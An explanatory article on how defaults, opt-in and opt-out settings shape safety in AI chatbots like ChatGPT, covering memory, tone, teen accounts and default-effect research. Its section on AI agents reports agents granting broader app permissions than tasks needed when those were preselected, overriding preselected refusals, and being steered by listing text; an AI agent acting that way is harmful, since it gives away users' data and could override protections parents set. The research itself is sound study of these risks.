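# Default settings and opt-out design as a safety measure in AI products

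## What is a default in an AI product?

A default is the setting that applies when the user makes no choice. Many people leave defaults unchanged, so whoever sets a default decides what a large share of users get. In AI products such as chatbots, the defaults that can affect safety include which AI model writes the answers, how warmly it talks, what information it retains from earlier conversations, and what a child's account can access. Changing a default can lower the risk to the people a feature might harm while leaving the feature available to everyone else.

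Someone who opens a free account with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in late 2026 has a model, GPT-6 Luna, before typing a word. OpenAI gives Luna to the Free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol to the Plus and Pro plans, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). The account also starts with a tone named Default, which OpenAI's help page about personalities describes as "clear and neutral". The data setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, so OpenAI may use the conversations to train its models, according to the company's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. A memory setting controls whether ChatGPT carries details from one chat into the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the memory controls but not their initial settings for personal accounts, so a new user has to open the settings to find out.

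### Terms

A feature is *opt-in* if it is off until the user, or someone with authority over the account, turns it on. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, for example, OpenAI's newer memory system is off by default. An administrator can make it available, and staff then decide whether to use it. An *opt-out* feature, such as the training setting on a personal ChatGPT account, is on until someone turns it off.

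In a *forced choice*, the user must pick an option before continuing, and no option is preselected. Clear examples in AI products are hard to find. ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, come close. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* tells users to choose "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. But it also says that users "can turn personalization off", which suggests that temporary chats are personalised by default. If so, this is an ordinary default with a visible switch.

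A *lock* is a setting that the user cannot change alone. On a linked teen account, a parent or guardian can manage ChatGPT's memory controls, and a parent's settings may also stop the teenager from changing the training setting.

*Placement* is where and how prominently an option appears, and *friction* is the steps, time or money needed to change a setting. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of AI features that companies had added to 53 existing apps and services. They drew on software they used daily and on tips from friends and followers, so the examples show what companies do but not how often they do it. They found that Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the conversation list, which is an example of placement. Users could not remove it, while ordinary chats moved down the list when nobody wrote in them. On X, users had to go through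 five steps to keep their personal data out of AI training, which is an example of friction. Wording can add friction too. Some apps let people decline an AI feature only with phrases like "maybe later", so the question comes back. Having to pay is also friction, as when a free ChatGPT user who would rather have Sol than Luna has to buy a subscription.

Strictly speaking, a feature that users can't turn off is not a default, because they have no alternative to choose. Beignon and colleagues report that the exercise app Strava introduced AI comments on users' activities without a way to turn them off.

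"Opt-out" is a confusing word in safety debates, because making a feature opt-out has opposite effects on safety depending on whether the feature is a protection or a risk. Suppose a chatbot has a filter for self-harm content and a romantic *companion character*, a chatbot with a name and personality, built for social or emotional conversation. A user who changes no settings gets both if they are opt-out and neither if they are opt-in. The most cautious arrangement is therefore an opt-out filter and an opt-in companion. A *protective default* is one that lowers exposure to a possible harm, and it can be opt-out, like this filter, or opt-in, like this companion.

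A few settings are hard to sort this way. Whether having memory on is protective, for example, depends on the harm in question. Memory might let a chatbot recall that a user is recovering from an eating disorder and steer away from diet plans, but it might also keep something the same user disclosed on a bad night and would rather forget.

### Where the defaults sit

AI products have defaults at several layers, and a company can change one layer without announcing anything about the others.

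The choice of model is the broadest default because the model produces everything the user reads. OpenAI changed this default for free users twice in about two months, first to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, as it announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and then to GPT-6 Luna in October. Neither change required any action from users. In some products, a *router*, software that decides which AI model answers each message, makes the choice, so the default is a rule rather than a single model.

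Persona and tone also have defaults. Besides Default, ChatGPT has six other styles, including Friendly, Efficient and Cynical, and users can also set single traits such as warmth to More, Default or Less, as OpenAI describes in *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's sample answers suggest that the style can matter to an anxious reader. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Default style replies that it is "totally normal to start spiraling a bit", while Efficient replies, "You are assuming intent from silence." Most people who get the comforting reply instead of the corrective one will not have chosen it. In a product built around companion characters, the character a newcomer sees first is also a default.

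Features form the third layer: companions, voice, connected apps and memory. A single switch can control a lot that the user doesn't see, and memory is an example. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved something only after a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that gathers context from past chats. In June 2026 the company announced a much expanded version in a post titled *Dreaming*, and presented it as an advantage that the process does not depend on explicit requests.

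Two studies measured how often ChatGPT saved memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated chat histories of 80 people, searching the message before each entry for words such as "remember" or "store". They found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) ran a similar search on data from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and put the share of automatic entries above 95%. A keyword search misses requests phrased differently, so the true share of automatic entries is probably a little lower in both studies, and both data sets are older than the June 2026 system. However, the results agree closely even though the samples come from very different countries. Memory has two defaults, whether it is on and what it does once it is on,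 and the second is harder to see. Dash and colleagues found health information in the stored memories of 35% of their participants, although OpenAI's documentation describes a system trained not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

The layers can also change together. The default model that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 drew on more of the user's past chats and uploaded files, and on Gmail if the user had connected it, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A user who changed no settings could still end up with a more personal chatbot.

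Age-based settings are defaults that depend on how old the user appears to be. A product may ask for a date of birth or use *age prediction*, which estimates from account behaviour whether a user is under 18. The estimate then determines a set of other defaults, so a wrong estimate gives a minor the adult settings or an adult the restricted ones.

The last layer is data use. By default, OpenAI trains on content from personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out, but does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. According to the OpenAI help page *What if I want to keep my history on*, the opt-out applies to new conversations, and OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if the user later rates a response in it with a thumbs up or down. The harm at this layer is mainly a loss of privacy rather than exposure to dangerous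 content, but the material can be very sensitive. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21% of the conversations they audited.

### Defaults and trained safety

Much of what makes a chatbot safe or unsafe comes from its training rather than its settings. Developers train models to refuse some requests and handle others with care, and that behaviour comes with the model wherever it runs. In October 2025, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise and support people in distress. The update took effect without a setting for users to turn on or off. OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that the update cut responses falling short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%.

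Roughly, a setting is a default if the user, a parent or an administrator can change it. OpenAI tells users that choosing a different personality does not change the safety rules ChatGPT follows. Turning memory off also does not disable a separate system that may use limited context from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations. Those rules and that system are fixed parts of the product. Protections for teenagers often combine defaults with fixed parts. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI trained its August 2026 models to avoid romantic roleplay and to avoid presenting themselves as substitutes for real relationships, and added what it calls "system-level protections" around the model.

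Trained safety and defaults overlap at one point, the choice of default model. When a company replaces that model, it also changes the trained behaviour for everyone who uses the default. For example, GPT-6 Luna became the default for free users, according to a News Wire article that an AI system wrote partly from OpenAI's safety report. Luna resisted attempts to break its safety rules better than the model it replaced, but did worse on a deliberately hard set of self-harm tests and on several tests for users under 18. OpenAI judged the failures generally low in severity and pointed to an extra filter for younger users that the scores don't reflect.

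### Who counts as vulnerable

Three groups matter most here: minors, people in a mental health crisis, and people who rely emotionally on a chatbot. The law defines who is a minor, though products are bad at identifying them. OpenAI's test categories give working descriptions of the other two groups. One category covers conversations with signs that a user may be experiencing "isolated delusions, psychosis, or mania", though a crisis can take other forms, such as suicidal thinking. The other covers "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". This category is hard to delimit, and OpenAI has said that its emotional reliance test is too easily triggered by friendly nicknames such as "bro".

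The groups overlap, so adding up their sizes would count some people twice. Their membership also changes. A person may set up an account while well and fall ill a year later with the original settings still in force. Vulnerability also depends on the harm. A lonely adult may be at risk from a companion character but at no special risk from violent images.

### Counting exposure

A simple formula connects a default to the number of vulnerable people it exposes:

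**Exposed vulnerable users = N × v × [s × d + (1 − s) × a]**

N is the number of users, and v is the share of them who are vulnerable to the harm in question. The *stay rate*, s, is the share who keep the default over a stated period. Among those who keep it, d is the share who encounter the risky material or feature during that period, and a is the corresponding share among those who switch to the alternative.

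In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, are vulnerable to harm from a companion character. The companion is on by default, and 90% of users leave it on for three months. Of those who leave it on, 10% have the kind of conversation that worries the designers. Of those who turn it off, 2% have such a conversation in the ordinary chat. The number of vulnerable users who have these conversations is therefore 20,000 × (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02), or 1,840.

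If the companion is opt-in instead and everything else stays the same, including the 90% who keep the default, the 2% exposure rate applies to those who stay and the 10% rate to those who switch. The number exposed is then 20,000 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10), or 560, which is 1,280 fewer than when the companion is on by default. With a stay rate of 60%, the two totals would be 1,360 and 1,040, a gap of 320, and at 50% there would be no gap. If the stay rate s is the same under both settings, the gap equals N × v × (2s − 1) × the difference between the two exposure rates, so a default matters only to the extent that people keep it and the options differ in risk.

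Friction and locks raise s. Placement can raise d even when no setting changes, because people use what is at the top of the screen. Safety training can lower both d and a. A forced choice has no default, so the share of people who pick each option replaces s.

In the biggest products, even a small share of users is a large number of people. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), so each tenth of a percentage point in v represents 1.2 million people. Readers cannot take v or d directly from the published safety tests, because OpenAI builds those tests around hard cases and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

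Two simplifications in the example probably make the opt-in version look better than it is. The example uses one stay rate for everybody, although the formula calls for the rate among vulnerable users, which may differ. It also assumes that people who look for the companion run the same 10% risk as people who found it switched on, but those who look for it may be the loneliest users. If 40% of them got into a worrying conversation, the opt-in total would be 1,160 instead of 560, and the benefit of changing the default would shrink by nearly half. The formula also counts each affected user once, so a user who talks to the companion for four hours every night counts the same as one who had a single bad conversation.

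## How strongly do defaults hold, and why?

People are much more likely to end up with an option when it is the default. Averaged over 58 studies, the effect would turn an even split between two options into roughly 77% against 23%. But results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one setting, and a default can change people's final outcomes far less than it changes their settings. Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, in areas such as pension plans and donor registers. The exception is a recent group of experiments on AI agents that choose for their users. In most of them, the agents kept preselected options at least as often as people do, though how often depended on the model and sometimes on the wording of one sentence.

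### Organ donors and pension savers

The best-known evidence on defaults is about organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people in an online experiment whether they would be donors, and varied the default. The opt-in group imagined having moved to a state where people are not donors unless they sign up, and could confirm or change that status. The opt-out group read the same story with donation as the default. A third group had to choose, with no default. Donors made up 42% of the opt-in group, 82% of the opt-out group and 79% of the group with no default.

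Johnson and Goldstein then compared consent rates in European countries. In the four opt-in countries, the share of people who had signed up ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. In the opt-out countries, the share who counted as donors ranged from 85.9% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, but the consent rate did not change.

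The country figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Austria's 99.98% mainly shows how few people had filled in a form to object, because even someone who had never heard of the rule counted as consenting to organ donation. The online experiment is small and hypothetical, but its three groups differed only in the question they were asked, and every participant saw their question.

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after an employer introduced automatic enrolment in its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that many American employers offer. Participation among new hires was 49% when they had to sign up and 86% when the employer enrolled them unless they objected. A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination.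 If employees had wanted a pension but been slow with the paperwork, that could explain the higher participation, but not why so many kept the same unpopular fund.

Both studies contain two stay rates, one for each direction. Of the new hires who had to sign up, 51% stayed out. Of those whom the employer enrolled, 86% stayed in. Switching a feature from opt-in to opt-out therefore raises the share of people who have it by

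**s_in + s_out − 1**

where s_in is the stay rate when the feature starts off and s_out is the stay rate when it starts on. For the pension plan this gives 0.51 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.37, or 37 percentage points. For the donation experiment it gives 0.58 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.40.

In the invented example of the companion chatbot, 90% of users keep the default whether it is on or off, an effect of 80 percentage points. That effect now looks too large. If the chatbot's users behaved like the employees, 86% would have the companion under opt-out and 49% under opt-in. Under opt-out, 1,776 vulnerable users would have a worrying conversation, compared with 1,184 under opt-in. Making the companion opt-in would then spare 592 people instead of 1,280, but that is still a third of the opt-out total.

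### Why people keep defaults

Researchers have three main explanations for why people keep defaults. Changing a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, and they judge gains and losses relative to it. All three can operate at once, so to tell them apart, researchers have to remove or change one and measure how much of the effect remains.

Effort is the most obvious reason defaults hold. Someone who wants to leave the default has to find the switch and decide whether to use it, and deciding may be harder when the question is unpleasant. One click was enough to change status in Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, which removed nearly all of the physical effort, but a gap of 40 points remained, so paperwork can't fully explain the effect. Johnson and Goldstein thought paperwork helped explain why the gap between countries was wider, since real donors and objectors have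 to fill in forms, make phone calls and send letters.

Researchers find it harder to remove mental effort than to add to it. In a 2014 experiment, Huh, Vosgerau and Morewedge had people choose between two snacks after seeing someone else choose. Participants busy with a demanding task were more likely to copy the other person, and the tendency weakened when more snacks were at stake. Copying a stranger's snack choice is only loosely like keeping a chatbot's settings, but the result fits the idea that people with little attention to spare fall back on whatever option is already in front of them.

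A default can also look like advice. Madrian and Shea concluded that the employees kept the default partly out of inertia and partly because they took it as investment advice from the company. To test this explanation, an experimenter can keep the number of clicks fixed and change who set the default or how the screen describes it. If more users keep a value when it is labelled a suggestion than when it is labelled a placeholder, effort can't explain the difference. A new user of an AI product who finds memory switched on may assume that the company judged it best for people like them, when the company may have chosen the setting for other reasons.

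The third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose two people have the same mixed feelings about a chatbot's memory. It saves them from repeating themselves, but it also keeps a record of things they would rather nobody kept. The person who starts with memory on leaves it on, because losing the convenience would matter more to them than gaining privacy. The other starts with memory off and leaves it off, since the added convenience wouldn't make up for the lost privacy.

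Loss aversion is the hardest explanation to isolate. A clean test would need a default that takes one click to change and that everybody knows was chosen by a coin toss. If that default still had an effect, it would be hard to attribute to the effort of switching or to people treating the default as advice. Neither the donation experiment nor the pension study had a default like that, so neither can show how much loss aversion contributed.

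The explanations matter to a designer because they predict different failures. A protection that holds only because the switch is hard to find will fail for anyone who has a strong reason to look for it or a friend who knows where it is. A protection that works as advice needs users who trust the company. If a protection works through loss aversion, timing matters a great deal, because switching off a companion character after six months of daily conversation takes away something the user had, while having it off from the first day does not.

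### The average and the spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The measure d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which allows studies of pensions and insurance to be compared on one scale. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the same researchers write that with two options, people choose the preselected one 27 percent more on average. If half of people would pick an option anyway, a standard conversion from d to odds implies that about 77% would pick it when it is the default, a similar increase in percentage points.

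The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, and the effect of a new default can easily fall outside it. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, points out how widely the 58 results vary. Their I² was 98%, meaning that almost all of the variation between studies reflects real differences in how well the defaults worked rather than sampling noise. Most of the studies found a positive effect, but many found no effect or found that people moved away from the default.

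The true average is probably also lower than 0.68, because experiments in which the default had no effect are less likely to be published, and a meta-analysis can miss them. Researchers disagree about how much this inflates the published effects of nudges in general, which are changes in presentation that steer people without removing any option. For defaults, which are one kind of nudge, the correction is uncertain because analysts have to estimate the missing results from available ones that vary widely.

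It is unclear what the successful defaults had in common. Jachimowicz and colleagues examined which mechanism each default relied on, but most of the original experimenters had not measured why their default worked. The meta-analysis therefore had to judge the mechanism after the fact, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution in reading the result, as Lemken notes in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*. This evidence can't reliably predict whether users will keep a given default, and results may differ between groups of people as well as between settings. An AI company can use its logs to measure how often users keep its own defaults, which would be more useful than any average over pension plans and donor registers.

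### When nothing is preselected

In the donation experiment, 79% of respondents agreed to donate under forced choice, with nothing preselected, which did not differ significantly from the 82% in the opt-out group. Only the opt-in group had a clearly lower rate. In a Gallup poll from 1993, ten years before the experiment, 85% of Americans approved of organ donation, but only 28% had signed a donor card. These results suggest that the opt-in default kept out willing donors, while the opt-out default led very few people to agree who would have declined if asked directly.

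According to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge", similarly argued for making people choose whether to join the donor register. They speculated that this could produce as many donors as presumed consent, the opt-out system in which everyone is a donor unless they object.

Forced choice works less cleanly in practice than in an experiment. When Virginia made people answer the donor question, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. Someone still has to decide what happens to them, which means setting a default. An AI product that makes new users choose between two levels of content filtering would face the same problem with everyone who taps the nearest button to get to the chat. The donation result also depends on most people already having a view. Approval of organ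 donation was high, whereas few newcomers to a chatbot will have an opinion on how its memory should work.

### From the setting to the outcome

Consent is only the first step towards a transplant, and defaults affect donations much less than they affect consent. The simple average consent rate is about 15% in opt-in countries and 98% in opt-out countries, more than six times as high. Johnson and Goldstein also analysed actual donations from deceased donors between 1991 and 2001, adjusting for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion. The opt-out default raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, an increase of 16.3%. Gimbel and colleagues, using 1999 data and more countries from Eastern Europe, found a larger rise, from 10.8 to 16.9 per million, or about 56%.

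Part of the reason is that other people still have a say. Families can object, perhaps more readily if their relative never opted out than if she signed a donor card. Doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent. Some organs also match nobody on the waiting list. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many, and stresses investment in the health services that recover organs.

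*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) measured how much employees had saved for retirement, rather than whether they had joined a plan. Automatic enrolment brought more people in, but it also kept people at a low contribution rate and in a cautious investment fund. In the study's sample, the two effects roughly cancelled out on average. The people with the least savings did gain, because far fewer of them had nothing at all.

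That last result is encouraging because it suggests a default may help the most vulnerable users even when the average does not change. But the default also held everyone else back, and the same could happen in AI products. A parent who would have chosen strict controls for a child may see that some protection is already on and leave it at the company's milder setting.

As the exposure formula implies, a default that all users keep does little to protect them if it is about as risky as the alternative. For example, teenagers could all leave on a daily time limit like TikTok's and still spend about as many hours in the app if the limit is easy to get past.

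### When an AI agent does the clicking

Increasingly, an AI agent rather than a person makes the choice, reading the page, filling in the form and confirming on the user's behalf. If the explanations above are right, defaults should have little hold on an agent, because clicking takes it almost no effort and it has no possessions to lose. Of the three mechanisms, only the implied recommendation would clearly still apply.

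Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a game that another team had already run with people. The player sees several baskets with hidden numbers of prizes, pays points to uncover some of the numbers, and picks a basket. In half of the games, the game first offers the player a default, which is the basket with the most prizes. Some prizes are worth more than others, so this basket is often a good choice but not always the best. People chose this basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with the offer. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it almost every time it was offered.

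People also accepted the default about as often when it was a poor basket as when it was the best one, but they accepted it less often than most of the models did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the human rate, though Gemini did so by declining the offer every time and then picking the same basket anyway in about nine out of ten games. Neither instructions to reason step by step nor examples of human play removed the models' sensitivity to nudges.

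These models are all old by now. The published version of the work, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), reports that recent reasoning models can be as little swayed by nudges as humans are in some configurations, but only inconsistently and with substantial computation.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested defaults in a setting closer to everyday use. The researchers had 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, shop in a simulated online grocery store and choose between two products in each of six categories. The researchers alternated which product they preselected, so agents would have chosen the preselected one half the time if defaults had no effect. Agents kept it about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with reasoning set to high.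 This effect was stronger than the one found in people in the experiment on which the study was based.

Models differed widely from the average. High reasoning reduced the share of preselected products that Gemini 3.5 Flash kept from 84% to 48%, which is no default effect, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of them with high reasoning. More reasoning did not make agents harder to steer in general. When the store instead marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, the share of agents that followed the label rose slightly with reasoning, from 96% to 98%.

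The grocery instructions described a meal with friends and gave no reason to prefer one kind of tomato to another, so an agent that kept the preselected tomatoes harmed nobody, and the result can hardly be called a failure. Permissions are a better test because the agent's choice can go against the user's interests.

In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built tasks that require an agent to grant an app access to, for example, photos, files or location. For each task they defined the minimum permission that would suffice, a broad permission that would also work but gives away more than necessary, and a refusal that blocks the task. They then varied only what the screen preselected. One of the three models they tested was GPT-6 Luna, which free ChatGPT accounts now get, though they ran it in their own test setup, not in ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of attempts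 in which the agent granted exactly the minimum, with the percentage of completed tasks in brackets.

| Preselected option | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82 (96) | 72 (92) | 88 (100) |
| Broad permission | 38 (92) | 12 (100) | 46 (100) |
| Minimum permission | 96 (64) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| No access | 82 (92) | 52 (58) | 90 (100) |

Preselecting the broad permission cut the rate of correct choices, meaning the minimum permission the task needed, by 42 to 60 percentage points. A user would have had no reason to notice, because the tasks still got done. GPT-6 Luna completed every task, so whenever it didn't choose the minimum, it must have granted too much. This happened in 54% of attempts when the broad permission was preselected and 12% when nothing was. But when refusal was preselected, the agent changed the setting every time, because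 the refusal stood in the way of finishing the task.

An agent may therefore override a default that protects the user because it blocks the task, yet keep a riskier one that is compatible with the task. In these tasks, overriding the refusal was right because the user had asked for something that required access. But the agent would need a way to distinguish a refusal that merely blocks the task from one that a parent or the user set on purpose.

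Wang and colleagues found that instructions and checks could lead the agents to choose narrower permissions. When told to grant only the minimum, the larger Qwen model made the correct choice under the broad default 74% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 66%, but the smaller Qwen model reached only 20%. Having GPT-6 Luna check its own choice before acting brought it to 100%. All three models reached 98–100% with a method in which a second copy of the model reads the permission options as plain text and never sees the screen, so the visual emphasis can't influence it. On tasks with two permissions to set at once, however, the smaller Qwen model did badly with or without the extra check, even when nothing was preselected.

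Wording can matter as much as preselection. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play two text games with a number already filled in. In one game, each player decides how much to take from a shared resource, from 0 to 30, and the number filled in was sometimes 26, which no sensible strategy recommends. Two versions of the screen text gave players the same information and the same freedom to change the number. GPT-5.4 put a probability of 27% on 26 when the text read "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want", and 88% when it read that the value "has been pre-filled" and that the player may keep it or choose another.

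Averaged across models, the default had the weakest effect in both games when the prompt told the model to select whatever number it preferred. In the resource game, pre-filling a value made it 42 percentage points more likely to be chosen under that permissive wording, and 70 points more likely when the text presented it as the system's suggestion. This is roughly what the recommendation theory predicts. But in the other game, in which players contribute to a common fund, the suggestion wording had a weaker effect than the neutral one. GPT-5.4 was also an exception when 26 was filled in, choosing it 50% of the time with the permissive wording and 27% with the neutral wording. Montero-Porras and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the shifts. They also switched reasoning off in the OpenAI models and used text games, so the size of the effect on a live website could be quite different.

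Sellers may already be adapting their listings to AI agents, on purpose or by imitation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers, and measured how well a listing's text predicts whether an AI model would select the product. After ChatGPT's release, the listings became more informative by this measure, by over 40% of the maximum possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change in how informative they were to people. The work is observational and concerns descriptions, not preselected options, but it suggests that a page can come to steer agents without looking any different to the people who might complain about it.

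A stay rate, s, measured on people can't be assumed to hold for agents. When an agent does the clicking, s depends on the combination of model, reasoning setting, instructions and screen text, and an update to any of them can change it overnight. Agents' errors are also less independent than people's. A thousand copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the grocery store would all have kept the preselected tomatoes, whereas a thousand people facing a bad default would vary slightly in their reactions, and some would object.

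Friction can also hinder AI agents less or more than it hinders people. A capable agent asked to opt its user out of AI training on X would easily complete the five steps required. Yet when Wang and colleagues added two confirmation dialogs to the minimum permission, task completion fell by 24 percentage points for the larger Qwen model, 12 for the smaller one and 4 for GPT-6 Luna. A confirmation screen that gives a person time to think may just make a weaker agent fail.

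## Do vulnerable users keep defaults more often than others?

Some vulnerable users probably keep defaults more often than other people, while others are probably quicker than average to change them. In experiments on money and health, defaults typically had two to five times as much effect on people with less relevant knowledge or lower social status. But someone who badly wants a risky feature has a reason to switch it on. The main studies of emotional reliance on chatbots did not measure how often reliant users keep a default, so it is unclear which tendency is stronger.

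If people with little knowledge, time or money keep defaults more often, the choice of default affects them most, for better or worse. But if the people most at risk from a feature are also the most eager to have it, a protective default may mostly protect people who would never have used the feature anyway.

### People who know less

Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, tested the first idea in a series of studies. In one experiment, 825 adults answered five questions about money, each with one option that would save the most. One question asked them to pick a credit card for someone who only ever makes the minimum payment, and the right answer was the card with the lowest interest rate. For each participant and question, the researchers randomly preselected the right answer, a wrong answer or nothing. People chose correctly 78% of the time when the right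 answer was preselected, 71% when nothing was and 62% when a wrong answer was.

The effect of defaults was over 2.2 times larger in the bottom half of socioeconomic status (a combination of education, occupation and income) than in the top half. If that ratio holds in percentage points, the overall 16-point gap between good and bad defaults was roughly 22 points for the bottom half and 10 for the top half. Defaults also had more effect on people who scored low on financial knowledge or numeracy. Once the researchers took those two scores into account, socioeconomic status no longer made a significant difference. The difference seems to come from knowing little about the decision, which is more common among poorer people.

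An experiment on COVID-19 precautions with 305 people in April 2020 fits this reading. The default effect was more than four times larger among people of below-average status. Financial literacy made no significant difference this time, but skill with health-related numbers did. For a chatbot, the relevant knowledge would be what memory retains, what a companion character is designed to do and where to change the settings. Vulnerable groups are not necessarily uninformed, since a 15-year-old may know more about these things than the parent who is supposed to supervise the account.

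Anxiety may also make people more likely to keep defaults. In the last of the main experiments, with 212 online participants and 75 business students, people with lower numeracy felt more anxious about the decisions, and defaults had more effect on anxious people. The experiment measured unease about a financial choice, not anxiety disorders, and the analysis can't show that the anxiety caused the larger effect. Socioeconomic status made no difference to the default effect in this experiment, possibly because the sample was less varied.

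People were also bad at noticing the influence. Participants in the first experiment expected to answer correctly 65% of the time with a good default and 64% with a bad one, but the actual figures were 78% and 62%. The participants most affected by defaults did not expect a larger effect than the others did. Users who don't think settings make a difference have little reason to check them.

Pension data suggest that the pattern extends beyond experiments. Mrkva and colleagues used a survey of American households in which 753 people said their employer had enrolled them automatically. Of these, 45% had kept the default contribution and 48% the default investments. People with lower status, and those who did not consider themselves sophisticated investors, were more likely to have kept the defaults. The answers were self-reported. Some people who opted out may have done so to save more, so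 the data don't show whether the default helped those who kept it. Mrkva and colleagues also cite working papers by Beshears and colleagues (2016) and Choukhmane (2021), which found that automatic enrolment increased savings more among younger and lower-income workers.

According to Mrkva and colleagues, Roberts argued in *Nudge-Proof* that poorer people may respond less to nudges because their circumstances leave them less able to act on them. Encouraging people to eat vegetables does little in a neighbourhood where nobody sells them. Similarly, a chatbot that suggests seeing a therapist by default won't help a user who can't afford one. The objection applies less to defaults such as content filters, which work without the user doing or buying anything.

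These participants all chose credit cards, pensions, household products or health precautions, and most had no strong feelings about the options. Mrkva and colleagues say the pattern may not hold where poorer people have stronger preferences and more expertise than others. A lonely person who has heard about a companion character from friends could well have both.

### People who want the feature

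The evidence on motivated users is less direct. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published joint research on emotional use of ChatGPT, based on more than three million conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day trial with close to 1,000 people. Very heavy use correlated with signs of emotional dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

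This makes it plausible that the people most at risk are also the most motivated, but it doesn't show what they do with settings. In the trial, the researchers assigned each participant to text or voice, so there was no default to keep or reject. Participants had much more say over how long they talked, so the link with heavy use could mean that long conversations make people dependent, that dependent people talk for longer, or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a correlation between dependence and heavy use, and calls the wider evidence on AI and mental health limited, with small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

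Newer figures on teenagers show how an average can hide heavy users. Teens average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to a Reuters report on OpenAI's data carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The article doesn't give the period over which OpenAI counted these sessions. But if 2% of teens used ChatGPT for three hours every day, they alone would add 3.6 minutes to the average, about a quarter of the 15 minutes.

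OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those users would have stopped anyway, so the reminders account for only part of that figure. And because OpenAI counted conversations rather than people, the heaviest users could be ignoring nearly every reminder while everyone else responds to most of them.

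Teenagers can also change some protective settings themselves. ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI applies by default to accounts it identifies as under 18, lets them adjust the chatbot's tone. A screenshot of a test account in Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* shows controls for making the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic, even though a linked parent account had parental controls active. OpenAI's rules for under-18s on romance and emotional dependence should limit what a warmer tone can lead to. The screenshot doesn't show how many teenagers make the chatbot warmer, or whether lonely teenagers do so more often.

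Many people come to rely on a chatbot without setting out to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how this can happen gradually, when someone uses a general chatbot for a task, mentions something personal, finds the reply comforting and comes back for more. It compares this to colleagues becoming friends at work, and cites an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions in which many members had started this way. That sample includes only people who ended up in such a community, so it can't show what share of ordinary users come to rely on a chatbot.

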